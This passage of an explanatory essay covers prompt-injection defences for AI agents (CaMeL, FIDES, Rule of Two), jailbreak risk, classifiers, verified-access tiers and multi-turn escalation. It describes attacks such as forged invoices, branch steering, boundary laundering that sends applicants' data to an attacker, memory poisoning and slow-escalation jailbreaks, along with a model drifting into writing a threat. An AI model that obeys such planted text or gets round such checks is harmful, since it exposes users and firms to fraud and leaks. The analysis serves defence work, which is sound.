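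But the attacker doesn't need the white text. An email can look like the printers' invoice, give the attacker's account number and contain no instructions. The quarantined model extracts the number correctly and the program pays that account as planned. Control-flow integrity is intact, but it covers only which steps the agent takes, and the firm still loses its money. CaMeL therefore has a second layer, a set of rules that the interpreter checks before each tool call. The interpreter knows that the account number came from an email, so the firm can forbid payments to any account number that didn't come from the supplier register or the clerk. The program then has to take the number from the register and only the amount from the email. A forged invoice can still overstate the amount, so the firm also needs a cap or a check against the purchase order.

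The main drawback is that the planning model has to commit to a plan before it has seen anything. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Those tasks favour CaMeL because, by the count in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of the 97 require a change of plan partway through. An agent told to pay a particular bill can foresee every step, but *AgentDyn* adds 60 tasks with steps the agent can't foresee, such as a checkout page that requires the shopper to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these. If the printers email to say the invoice is on their customer portal, the program has no step for fetching it, and the task fails.

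### Labels and the Rule of Two

Microsoft's FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent keep planning as it goes. Every piece of data carries one label for whether the firm trusts its source and another listing who may read it. When software combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. Before each tool call, a checker applies two kinds of rule. An action with consequences can go ahead only if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context, and data can go only to people allowed to read it. The firm can apply the first rule to only some parts of a call, so a payment might need a trusted account number but accept a payment reference copied from an email.

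The planning model keeps its context trusted by working with variables that hold untrusted text, without reading the text itself. It can open a variable if it has to, but from then on its context counts as untrusted and the checker blocks payments. It can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. If it asks whether an email contains an invoice, the email's author can influence the plan by at most one bit.

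With the rules on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES, while 152 succeeded against an undefended agent. With the rules off, 21 got through even though FIDES was still hiding untrusted text, so the rules are essential. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right. It also leaves open what an outsider can infer from the order of the agent's actions, since closing that gap as well would block most useful work. The cost in completed tasks was high with GPT-4o, the model the researchers mainly used:

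| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES with rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. Better models won't recover everything, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

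Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES because real agents usually ask a person before taking a consequential action. The undefended agent's score therefore assumes many human approvals that nobody counted. Their agent takes the rules into account when planning, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But this also marks the whole email as trusted, including any line the user didn't notice, so approving each action may be better for payments.

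Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) requires much less engineering. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The invoice agent does all three, so the firm must either have a person approve each payment or remove one of the three, perhaps by letting the agent read email only from known senders. The rule prevents a planted instruction from going all the way from a stranger's text through private data to an outside action. It doesn't track individual values, so it doesn't help if a criminal has taken over the printers' mailbox. Meta also warns that users may confirm a request without reading it, and that the rule suits background agents poorly, since nobody is there to approve their actions.

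### What the surrounding system can guarantee

These designs change what the firm has to prove about the model. Let P(y | c) be the probability that the model produces output y in context c. Let G(y) be 1 if the surrounding software would carry out a forbidden action on receiving y, and 0 if it would not. The chance of a forbidden action in context c is

Σ P(y | c) × G(y), over all outputs y

If G(y) is 0 for every output, this sum is 0 in every context, including the worst one an adversary could write. The firm doesn't have to search for that context, and the attacker's number of tries doesn't matter. The firm only needs to check a few rules and the program that enforces them.

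The model can then meet an average-case standard for the rest of its work, where it will sometimes pick the wrong month's invoice or write a program that crashes. The worst-case standard applies only to the payment rules, and a firm could plausibly meet both standards.

The argument depends on G being 0, and papers show several ways it might not be. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a screen. Plans for such agents need many branches, because the planner can't know in advance what each page will look like. An attacker who draws a fake button can make the agent take a harmful branch that was already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering, and the adapted system needed redundant checks of what was on the screen to counter it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents 101 tasks to measure the problem and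 a defence that limits in advance what each branch may do. The invoice program has hardly any branches, so it is much less exposed than an agent that clicks through websites.

The enforcing software can also have flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. If a program changes a value only when an email contains a certain word, the value may keep its trusted label when the word is absent, even though the email's author in effect chose it.

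Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tested, but few people have attacked these designs as persistently. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tried to do so with Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. They used a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that updates the permissions did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The researchers think its disguised wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to about 27%.

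Finding no successful attacks in a benchmark is weak evidence for CaMeL too. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and attacked five models with a fixed set of injections. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, but the attacker in BrowseSafe++, who could revise the attacks, succeeded against the same model on 65% of tasks. The best reason to trust CaMeL is the argument from its design, which anyone can check, and the benchmark scores add little to it.

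### Harm that needs no action

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to summarise what the printers have said about their bank details. A forged email says that the account has changed and that the firm's finance director confirmed it by phone on Tuesday. The agent summarises this accurately, and the clerk updates the supplier register by hand. The agent has broken no rule, but the next payment goes to the attacker because the trusted register now contains the attacker's account number.

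None of the three designs covers attacks that only change text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers exclude them, and Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answers among the rule's limits. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and they did not count attacks that only altered text as real successes. Detectors may not help either. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injection defences, includes cases where the attacker wants the agent to do the user's task but give a wrong answer. Such an attack can consist entirely of false statements, with no instruction for a detector to find.

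An average-case standard for everything except actions is therefore too lenient. When the agent summarises a stranger's email, the stranger chooses the context, so the reasons for a worst-case standard still apply. An average-case standard is enough for text that the agent bases only on sources with ordinary authors, such as the supplier register or the clerk's own files.

The firm can't write a rule that blocks false sentences, but it can limit what they cause. The agent can present the summary as the sender's claim and link to the email. *PIArena* recommends checking content against trusted sources, and here that means someone phoning the printers on a number from the register. The approval screen matters most, because if the model writes the explanation that the clerk reads before approving a payment, a hostile email can influence what it says. Ordinary code should instead fill in the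 screen with the account number, the amount and the source of each.

### Memory and messages from other agents

Identifying who wrote a part of the context is harder when the immediate writer is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent directed a database agent and a messaging agent, all using CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The directing agent correctly stored the database agent's reply in a variable as untrusted data. It then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to its program that sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

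Each agent's own guarantee still held, but the system as a whole had none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if a system has at least two agents that can pass results to each other, and any tool that returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data change the system's plan.

Their remedy splits each message between agents into two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL used boundary laundering. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent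 CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and adding the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. So far the guarantee covers only systems where each agent takes orders from a single other agent, not ones where agents share a workspace or write to each other freely.

Logins don't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take. Likewise, a verified message from the firm's database agent proves which agent sent it, but not who wrote the text inside.

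Memory causes the same problem over time. On Monday the agent reads a forged email and saves a note that the printers have a new account. On Thursday it treats the note as its own, and the email is no longer in the context. Narisetty and colleagues count saved memory and the output of other agents as untrusted by default, and they found that every design they surveyed was vague about how data gets its first label. An action can also be wrongly labeled as the user's. According to Constantin, the company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could forge the click that starts a task in Claude for Chrome, which did not check whether the click was real.

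A note should therefore carry the label of the least trusted source that could have contributed to it, and if nobody knows the source, the firm should assume a stranger wrote it. If the firm applies this rule strictly, most of an agent's memory becomes untrusted within weeks, so the firm has to keep the few facts that payments depend on somewhere the agent can't write. A saved note can then remind the clerk that the printers' bill is due on Friday, but the account number always comes from the register.

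## Mixed populations of ordinary and hostile users

Most people who use a public chatbot want things like recipes or help with a spreadsheet, but a few want help breaking into a stranger's computer. The invoice firm could separate a clerk's request from a supplier's email because the two reached the agent by different routes. The chatbot receives ordinary and hostile requests through the same message box, from accounts that usually look alike. Taken literally, the test therefore requires a worst-case standard for everyone. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each group causes.

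### Ordinary failures and hostile successes

Suppose N people use the service each day and a share e of them is hostile. An ordinary user has a chance q of meeting a harmful failure that day, which does harm S₁ on average. A hostile user has a chance a of getting what they want, which does harm S₂. The expected harm per day is

N × (1 − e) × q × S₁ + N × e × a × S₂

If 1,000 of a million users are hostile and q is 1 in 100,000, the 999,000 ordinary users encounter about 10 harmful failures a day. If each hostile user makes 50 attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the repeated-attempts formula gives a = 9.5%. About 95 hostile users then succeed, so hostile users cause about 90% of the harmful outcomes despite being 0.1% of all users.

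That balance changes easily:

| Change to the example | Ordinary failures a day | Hostile successes a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 95 |
| Only 100 of the million users are hostile | 10 | 9.5 |
| Each hostile user gets 5 tries | 10 | 10 |
| The chance per try falls to one in a million | 10 | 0.05 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that works 90% of the time | 10 | 900 |

If every outcome were equally bad, the two groups would cause equal harm when about 105 of the million users were hostile, but outcomes seldom are. Suppose the hostile users only want a screenshot of the chatbot swearing, while an ordinary failure gives dangerous advice to someone who is ill. If the advice is a thousand times as bad, the 10 ordinary failures do about a hundred times as much harm as the 95 hostile successes. If the hostile users instead want a working cyberattack, and that is a thousand times as bad as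 an ordinary failure, one hostile user every ten days would do as much expected harm as all the ordinary failures together. A firm therefore needs to do this calculation separately for each kind of harm.

A single limit on the average over all traffic, including attackers, would be simpler, but a and e can both change overnight while the model stays the same.

### Shared jailbreaks

The 0.2% chance of success per try applies when each hostile user works alone. Once one of them posts a reliable method, the others can copy it. Each of the 1,000 then has a 90% chance of success on the first try, and the post may also attract people who would never have tried on their own.

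Sharing jailbreaks matters most for a well-defended service. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the 1,000 hostile users would succeed about 18 times a year through separate attempts. A public jailbreak that worked for one day would add 900 successes, about as many as separate attempts would produce in 49 years. Most of the expected harm then comes from the few days when a public method works, and the firm can reduce it by fixing holes faster as well as by making them rarer.

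Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker can get it. A method that is already public gets the top score on the last measure, and one that a trusted researcher found after months of work and kept confidential gets zero. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale roughly amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as the second half of the harm formula does. Anthropic may raise the level if it has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

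The baseline for the first score changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### One strict standard for everybody

The simplest policy is to apply a worst-case standard to every user and topic. The firm doesn't have to estimate e or decide which users to trust, and it gets some protection against dangers nobody thought to list. Treating all users alike is also hard to game if an attacker can open the same kind of account as a student.

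Stricter filters also affect ordinary users, who outnumber hostile users 999 to 1. If a filter strict enough to stop all 95 successes also interrupted 1% of ordinary users, it would interrupt about 10,000 people a day, or 105 for each success it prevented. That would be well justified if the 95 people wanted working cyberattacks, but absurd if they wanted swear words.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals out but couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it suspended both models for every user. Access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a filter blocks a security engineer because the firm can't distinguish the engineer from an attacker.

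### Strict standards for dangerous subjects

Anthropic's usual policy is narrower. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones for organisations Anthropic has vetted. A Fable user who wants help with a sonnet or a tax return should therefore rarely trigger the cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

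Classifiers, smaller models that read the traffic and decide whether to stop it, do most of the filtering. Anthropic's method goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which starts from a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is permissible in a subject. The researchers used it to generate artificial examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, so it can catch harmful answers however strange the prompt. That helps against many-shot jailbreaking, where the attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and against nonsense strings optimised by computer to break the model. An attacker can respond by telling the model to write its answer in a form that the output classifier won't recognise, so the input classifier looks for such requests.

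Separate classifiers for the request and the answer can miss harm that only appears when the two are read together. For example, a prompt might set up a code in which each ingredient of a soup stands for a chemical, so that the answer reads like a soup recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) replaced the old output classifier with one that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. Running this classifier on every message takes a lot of computation, so classifiers that need less screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to it. Some of the screening applies simple formulas to the guarded model's internal activity. The finished system needed one fortieth of the computation of the conversation-reading classifier alone, and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

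In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. This is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject. It is weaker evidence about a hostile user who needs only one answer, because an attacker who got seven of the eight would not have counted as a success. If the 1,000 hostile users in the example each spent an hour a day, they would pass 1,700 hours within two days.

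Anthropic gave government testers in the US and the UK several early versions of its classifiers, and the testers found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after deployment. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) or evading defences. But the partner used known techniques and single requests, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly shown that such tests are too easy. Soon after the launch, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

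The export controls followed a different report, from Amazon. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

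Some of these false alarms come from the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than earlier models. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them so that it could release the model for everything else.

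The safeguards make the service slightly worse for other users. When a classifier stops a request, an older model usually answers instead. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of Fable 5's sessions at launch. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although none of the tasks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for these models reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than with Opus 5.

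### Estimating the hostile share

The formula needs a value for e, and the closest published figures are the rates at which filters trigger. The Hacker News points out that the 5% figure covers every fallback to the older model, including blocks of genuine attacks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. It is also an upper limit on the misuse the classifiers caught, and it excludes the misuse they missed. Perez and Sharma's 0.05% has the same problems.

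Let π be the share of requests that are misuse, t the share of misuse that the filter catches, and u the share of harmless requests that it stops by mistake. The filter then fires on a share

f = π × t + (1 − π) × u

of all requests. Suppose f is 0.049% and t is 90%. That is what a firm would see if 0.01% of requests were misuse and the false-alarm rate were 0.04%. It is also what a firm would see if 0.05% were misuse and the false-alarm rate were 0.004%. The two cases differ fivefold in misuse, and the firing rate can't separate them.

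People could separate them by reading a random sample of the stopped requests and counting the real attacks. To find t, they would also have to read a sample of the requests that got through, where misuse is much rarer. If one in 20,000 of those were misuse, they would need to read 60,000 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. They would also tend to miss the misuse that matters most, because a request disguised well enough to fool a classifier may fool a person too.

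The hostile share also depends on what the firm counts. In the example, hostile people are 0.1% of users, but if an ordinary user sends ten messages a day, the hostile users' 50,000 tries are about 0.5% of messages. A figure for users and a figure for sessions from the same service can therefore differ several times over and both be correct. Any figure measured behind a strong filter also leaves out hostile users who gave up or went to another service, some of whom would return if the filter were removed.

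A firm can reasonably defend a range of values for e, perhaps a wide one. For swearing, the firm may choose the same policy across that whole range. For help with a biological weapon, even the lowest value may be too high, and this is the best argument for choosing standards by subject.

### The same request from two kinds of user

Filtering by subject works badly where harmless and harmful users ask for the same thing. A security tester and an attacker both want to know whether a server has a flaw and how to get in through it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 post in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. They object to the widespread assumption that developers can build safety into the model, and blame it for heavy spending on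 pre-release attack tests and on repairing brittle training.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a request comes from a hostile user. Suppose one user in a thousand is hostile and hostile users ask for help exploiting a server flaw 50 times as often as ordinary users do. Only about one in 21 people making that request is hostile, so a filter that blocks it turns away about 20 ordinary users for each hostile one. If hostile users ask for ransomware 100,000 times as often as ordinary users, 99% of the people asking for it are hostile, and blocking the request turns away almost no ordinary users.

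The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. The ransomware case supports this, since a model that refuses everyone is nearly always right. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument on the server flaw, because the request doesn't contain the fact needed to decide whether to help.

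Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 along similar lines, into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a network to test it, low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes fixing known flaws and analysing logs. Anthropic says that whether a high-risk request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It planned to block the whole high-risk class until it had better ways of giving access only to people it knew. The prohibited class also includes some legitimate work. Security teams regularly practise evading defences, but Anthropic blocks help with it because real attackers use it so often.

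### Access by verified identity

If a request can't show who sent it, the firm can find out before the conversation starts. It can then split its users into groups with different values of e and apply a different standard to each. Suppose identity checks on the million users produce a verified group of 10,000 security professionals, only one of whom is hostile. Lifting the cybersecurity filter for everyone would open the model to 1,000 hostile users, while lifting it only for the verified group would restore the tool to 9,999 legitimate professionals and open it to one hostile user.

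OpenAI launched a scheme of this kind in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it expanded the scheme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). The highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive work with fewer restrictions. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels: standard safeguards for everyone, more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a most permissive version with stronger checks and more control over accounts.

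Anthropic was more cautious at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's thousands with the roughly 40 organisations that Anthropic was letting use Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for wide release. In October it moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the general models still block most cybersecurity work, and that vetted professionals can apply for one of three tiers:

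| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 |

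Tiers don't remove the need for a worst-case standard. The one hostile person among the 10,000 faces fewer obstacles than the thousand outside, and each success could do much more harm. So the permissive tiers have fewer seats and stricter entry conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the scheme's help page, also lists uses that no tier allows, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world. A firm can require its safeguards against those few uses to withstand a determined attacker, and judge the rest of the tier's work mainly by how often it fails honest professionals.

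Anthropic also offers some of the same capability without letting customers write freely to the model. Claude Security, which the company sells to all its enterprise customers, scans their code for flaws and proposes repairs for a person to review. According to the system card, it runs on Mythos 5.1. A hostile customer controls much less of the context in this service, which brings it nearer to the average-case side of the test. They still control the code, though, and could submit somebody else's program to learn where its flaws are. The verification programme makes a similar distinction for products that its members build on Claude. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

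### Stolen accounts and claims the model can't check

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. OpenAI says an attacker who has taken over a person's email or phone number can use it to recover their ChatGPT account. Its stronger protection requires passkeys or physical keys and turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message. Thieves will probably put more effort into verified accounts because they are better targets than ordinary ones.

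Anthropic's conditions target the same problem. Organisations in the Defense tier must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they may not use long-lived keys at all. In the two higher tiers, every administrator counts as a user. If an organisation that works through the API exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under, which discourages staff from sharing logins. Anthropic can remove an organisation for serving outside customers without separate approval, because one verified firm could otherwise resell access to thousands of unchecked people.

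A hostile user may not need to steal anything if the model accepts a false claim of authorisation. They can type "I am testing this network for its owner", just as a real tester would. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Training could make the model accept fewer of these claims, but it would then also turn down more honest testers, because the true and false claims are the same text. As with a payment instruction in a stranger's email, permission has to come from a source that the writer of the message can't alter, such as an access grant attached to the account.

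Knowing who a user is also doesn't show that they are authorised to run a particular test. A licensed penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this relies on the applicant's word, which the model can't check when a request arrives.

The security practitioner Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such programmes to the checks that banks carry out on customers. A bank confirms a customer's identity, learns their normal activity so that it can spot departures from it, and examines riskier customers more closely. Anthropic similarly keeps the data of people in its programme to monitor for misuse, although some organisations can get an exemption for internal work. An individual applicant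 also needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that an outside company, Persona, holds those images for Anthropic. That would be a lot of sensitive information to ask of someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

### Attempt limits and bans

Limiting each hostile user to five tries instead of 50 reduces their successes in the example from 95 a day to about 10. But a service can't count tries without recognising them. A cap of five messages for everyone would annoy ordinary users long before it stopped an attacker, so in practice the service has to count the messages its filter flags.

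Suppose the filter flags one in ten of a hostile user's failed tries and the service closes the account at the first flag. The user then gets about ten tries on average and has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban. The 1,000 hostile users succeed about 20 times a day instead of 95. If a banned user can open a new account in a minute, though, five accounts give them about 50 tries again, and their chance goes back to 9%. Bans therefore work much better together with identity checks, which limit how many accounts one person can open.

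Banning users at the first flag also removes innocent people. Perez and Sharma's system refused 0.05% of traffic, so its false-alarm rate could be no higher than that. At that rate, an ordinary user who sends ten messages a day has about a 0.5% chance of a false flag each day, and the service would ban about 5,000 innocent people daily. Waiting for a second flag on the same day would reduce that to about 11, but hostile successes would rise from about 20 to about 38.

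False alarms don't fall at random, though that calculation assumes they do. A nurse who asks about overdoses or an engineer who tests firewalls will trigger the filter repeatedly in the course of honest work. Most wrongful bans would fall on people like these, who would also benefit most from a verified tier. After a second flag, the firm can tell a user how to apply for access, and ban only those who keep asking for things that no tier allows.

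Neither measure does much about a public jailbreak, which works on the first try and may raise no flag, so the service depends on hearing about the method early. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and says it is setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. In the example, where a public method produces 900 successes a day, finding and blocking the method two hours sooner would prevent about 75 of them if the attempts came evenly through the day.

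## Users who drift into misuse during a conversation

Identity checks, bans and filters work best when a user is either ordinary or hostile from the first message, but some conversations start out ordinary and become harmful. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to help with a letter to a landlord who won't repair the boiler, and forty messages later the chatbot might write a message threatening the landlord's children.

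### Three explanations for one transcript

The tenant may have wanted the threat all along. In that case, they expected a plain request to fail, so they began with the boiler and made each message slightly nastier than the last. The messages about the boiler were then part of a slow escalation by a hostile user.

A tenant may start a conversation wanting only to get heating. The landlord ignores three letters, the tenant gets angrier, and somewhere between the tenth message and the fortieth the tenant decides to frighten the landlord. Nobody could have predicted that change from the opening request.

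The tenant may also never have wanted a threat. They vented, and the model matched their tone a little more closely with each reply. When they asked for "something he can't ignore", the model introduced the threat. In that case, the tenant was still an ordinary user, and it was the model's behaviour that drifted.

The test gives a different answer in each case. A hostile user who escalates slowly wrote every message, including the harmless ones, to make the model fail, so the worst-case standard applies from the start. If the model slips in a conversation with an ordinary user, no adversary has written any of the context, and an average-case standard is enough as long as the average covers long conversations. The tenant whose aims changed was an ordinary user until they decided to get the model to write a threat, and an adversary afterwards. They are probably a weak adversary, with no plan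 and no knowledge of what works, but the thirty friendly messages they had already written in good faith may make the model more willing to help.

The firm can't tell whether it is dealing with a patient attacker, a user who has lost their temper, or a model that slips, because the user's words could be the same in all three cases. A public service needs a defence against slow escalation anyway, because some of its users are hostile from the start. A defence that stops a patient attacker should usually stop someone who has lost their temper. It may do nothing about a model that slips, because a filter for hostile requests won't find any if the user never makes one.

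### How risk accumulates over turns

Let h₁ be the probability that the model's first reply is harmful, h₂ the probability that the second is harmful given everything before it, and so on. The chance that a conversation of T turns contains at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)

The formula for an attacker who improves with each try also applies to a user who isn't trying to cause a failure. Suppose the risk is 0.01% per turn for 20 turns and 1% per turn for the next 30. The chance of getting through all 50 turns safely is 0.9999^20 × 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about 26% of these conversations fail. A tester who measured only first replies would find a risk of 0.01% and, assuming that rate for all 50 turns, would expect 0.5% to fail, about a fiftieth of the true figure.

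A standard for whole conversations can't use a fixed list of contexts, because what a user writes next depends on what the model has just replied. Let u instead stand for a user's way of conducting a conversation: how they open, how they respond to each reply and when they stop. Let H(u) be the probability that a conversation with that user does harm, judged from the whole transcript. The average-case standard becomes

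Σ D(u) × H(u) ≤ α

where D(u) is how often that sort of user turns up. The worst-case standard becomes

max H(u), over all u in A, ≤ β

where A now contains every strategy available to an adversary. The product formula gives H only when the harm lies in a single reply. Judging the whole transcript also covers a set of replies that are harmless one by one and harmful together.

The measured risk depends heavily on whether a firm averages over replies, all conversations or only long ones. Suppose 990 of 1,000 conversations last four turns and ten last 50, with the risks above. About 0.08% of replies are harmful and 0.3% of all conversations fail, but 26% of the long ones do. The ten long conversations account for 87% of the expected failures, so a firm should set a separate limit for long conversations, as it would for vulnerable users.

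OpenAI's method of simulating deployment covers part of this problem, because Williams and colleagues had the new model continue real conversations, some of which were already long. But an older model had written all the earlier replies. If the new model would have started egging the tenant on at the tenth message, the simulation wouldn't show it, because the transcript contains the older model's calmer answers. To estimate H, a tester has to let the new model write every reply while a person or another model plays the user.

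### What tests over whole conversations find

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" That works if the input is a whole conversation. If it's a single message, the tester misses all three kinds of drift. A model passes if it refuses a plain request for a threat, but a user who escalates slowly would never send one. The opening message from the tenant whose aims changed looks harmless. The phrase "something he can't ignore" looks innocent without the forty messages of mounting anger that led the model to misread it.

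By 2024, researchers had published jailbreaks that relied on this gap. The attacker opened with a harmless question, then repeatedly referred back to the model's own answers and asked it to go a little further. Models that had refused the request when asked directly often complied by the end.

Developers now test models over many turns. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a brief for each simulated user, covering the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. For the election tests, for instance, Anthropic ran twelve scenarios ten times each, with users who escalated step by step. The table compares the results with those for single messages.

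| Subject | Harmless replies to single messages | Conversations handled appropriately | The same, with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 90% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The number of turns alone probably doesn't explain the first row. If every reply had an independent 99.28% chance of being harmless, it would take about 51 turns for the share of conversations with no harmful reply to fall to 69%. Later turns are probably riskier, but the two columns also measure different things. The conversation tests have their own grading rules for each subject, and some lapses were much milder than "harmful" suggests. Opus 5 wrote long, roundabout answers to people in distress, gave too much detail, speculated about diagnoses and sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking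 help.

The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Of the five models that Anthropic compared on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, Mythos 5 had the best score on single messages (99.67%) and the worst on conversations (54%). The margins of error on the conversation scores are wide (±9 points for Opus 5 and ±14 for Mythos 5), so the order at the bottom could easily change. Still, a firm choosing a model for a counselling service would learn very little from single-message scores that all fall between 98.8% and 99.7%.

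These conversation scores don't measure how well the model meets either standard. The simulated users were trying to steer the model towards harm, so the 69% score doesn't show how often an ordinary person in distress gets a good conversation. Each simulated user also followed a fixed brief and couldn't learn from failed attempts, so a determined attacker could do better. Anthropic also ran the tests without the monitoring it uses in its products.

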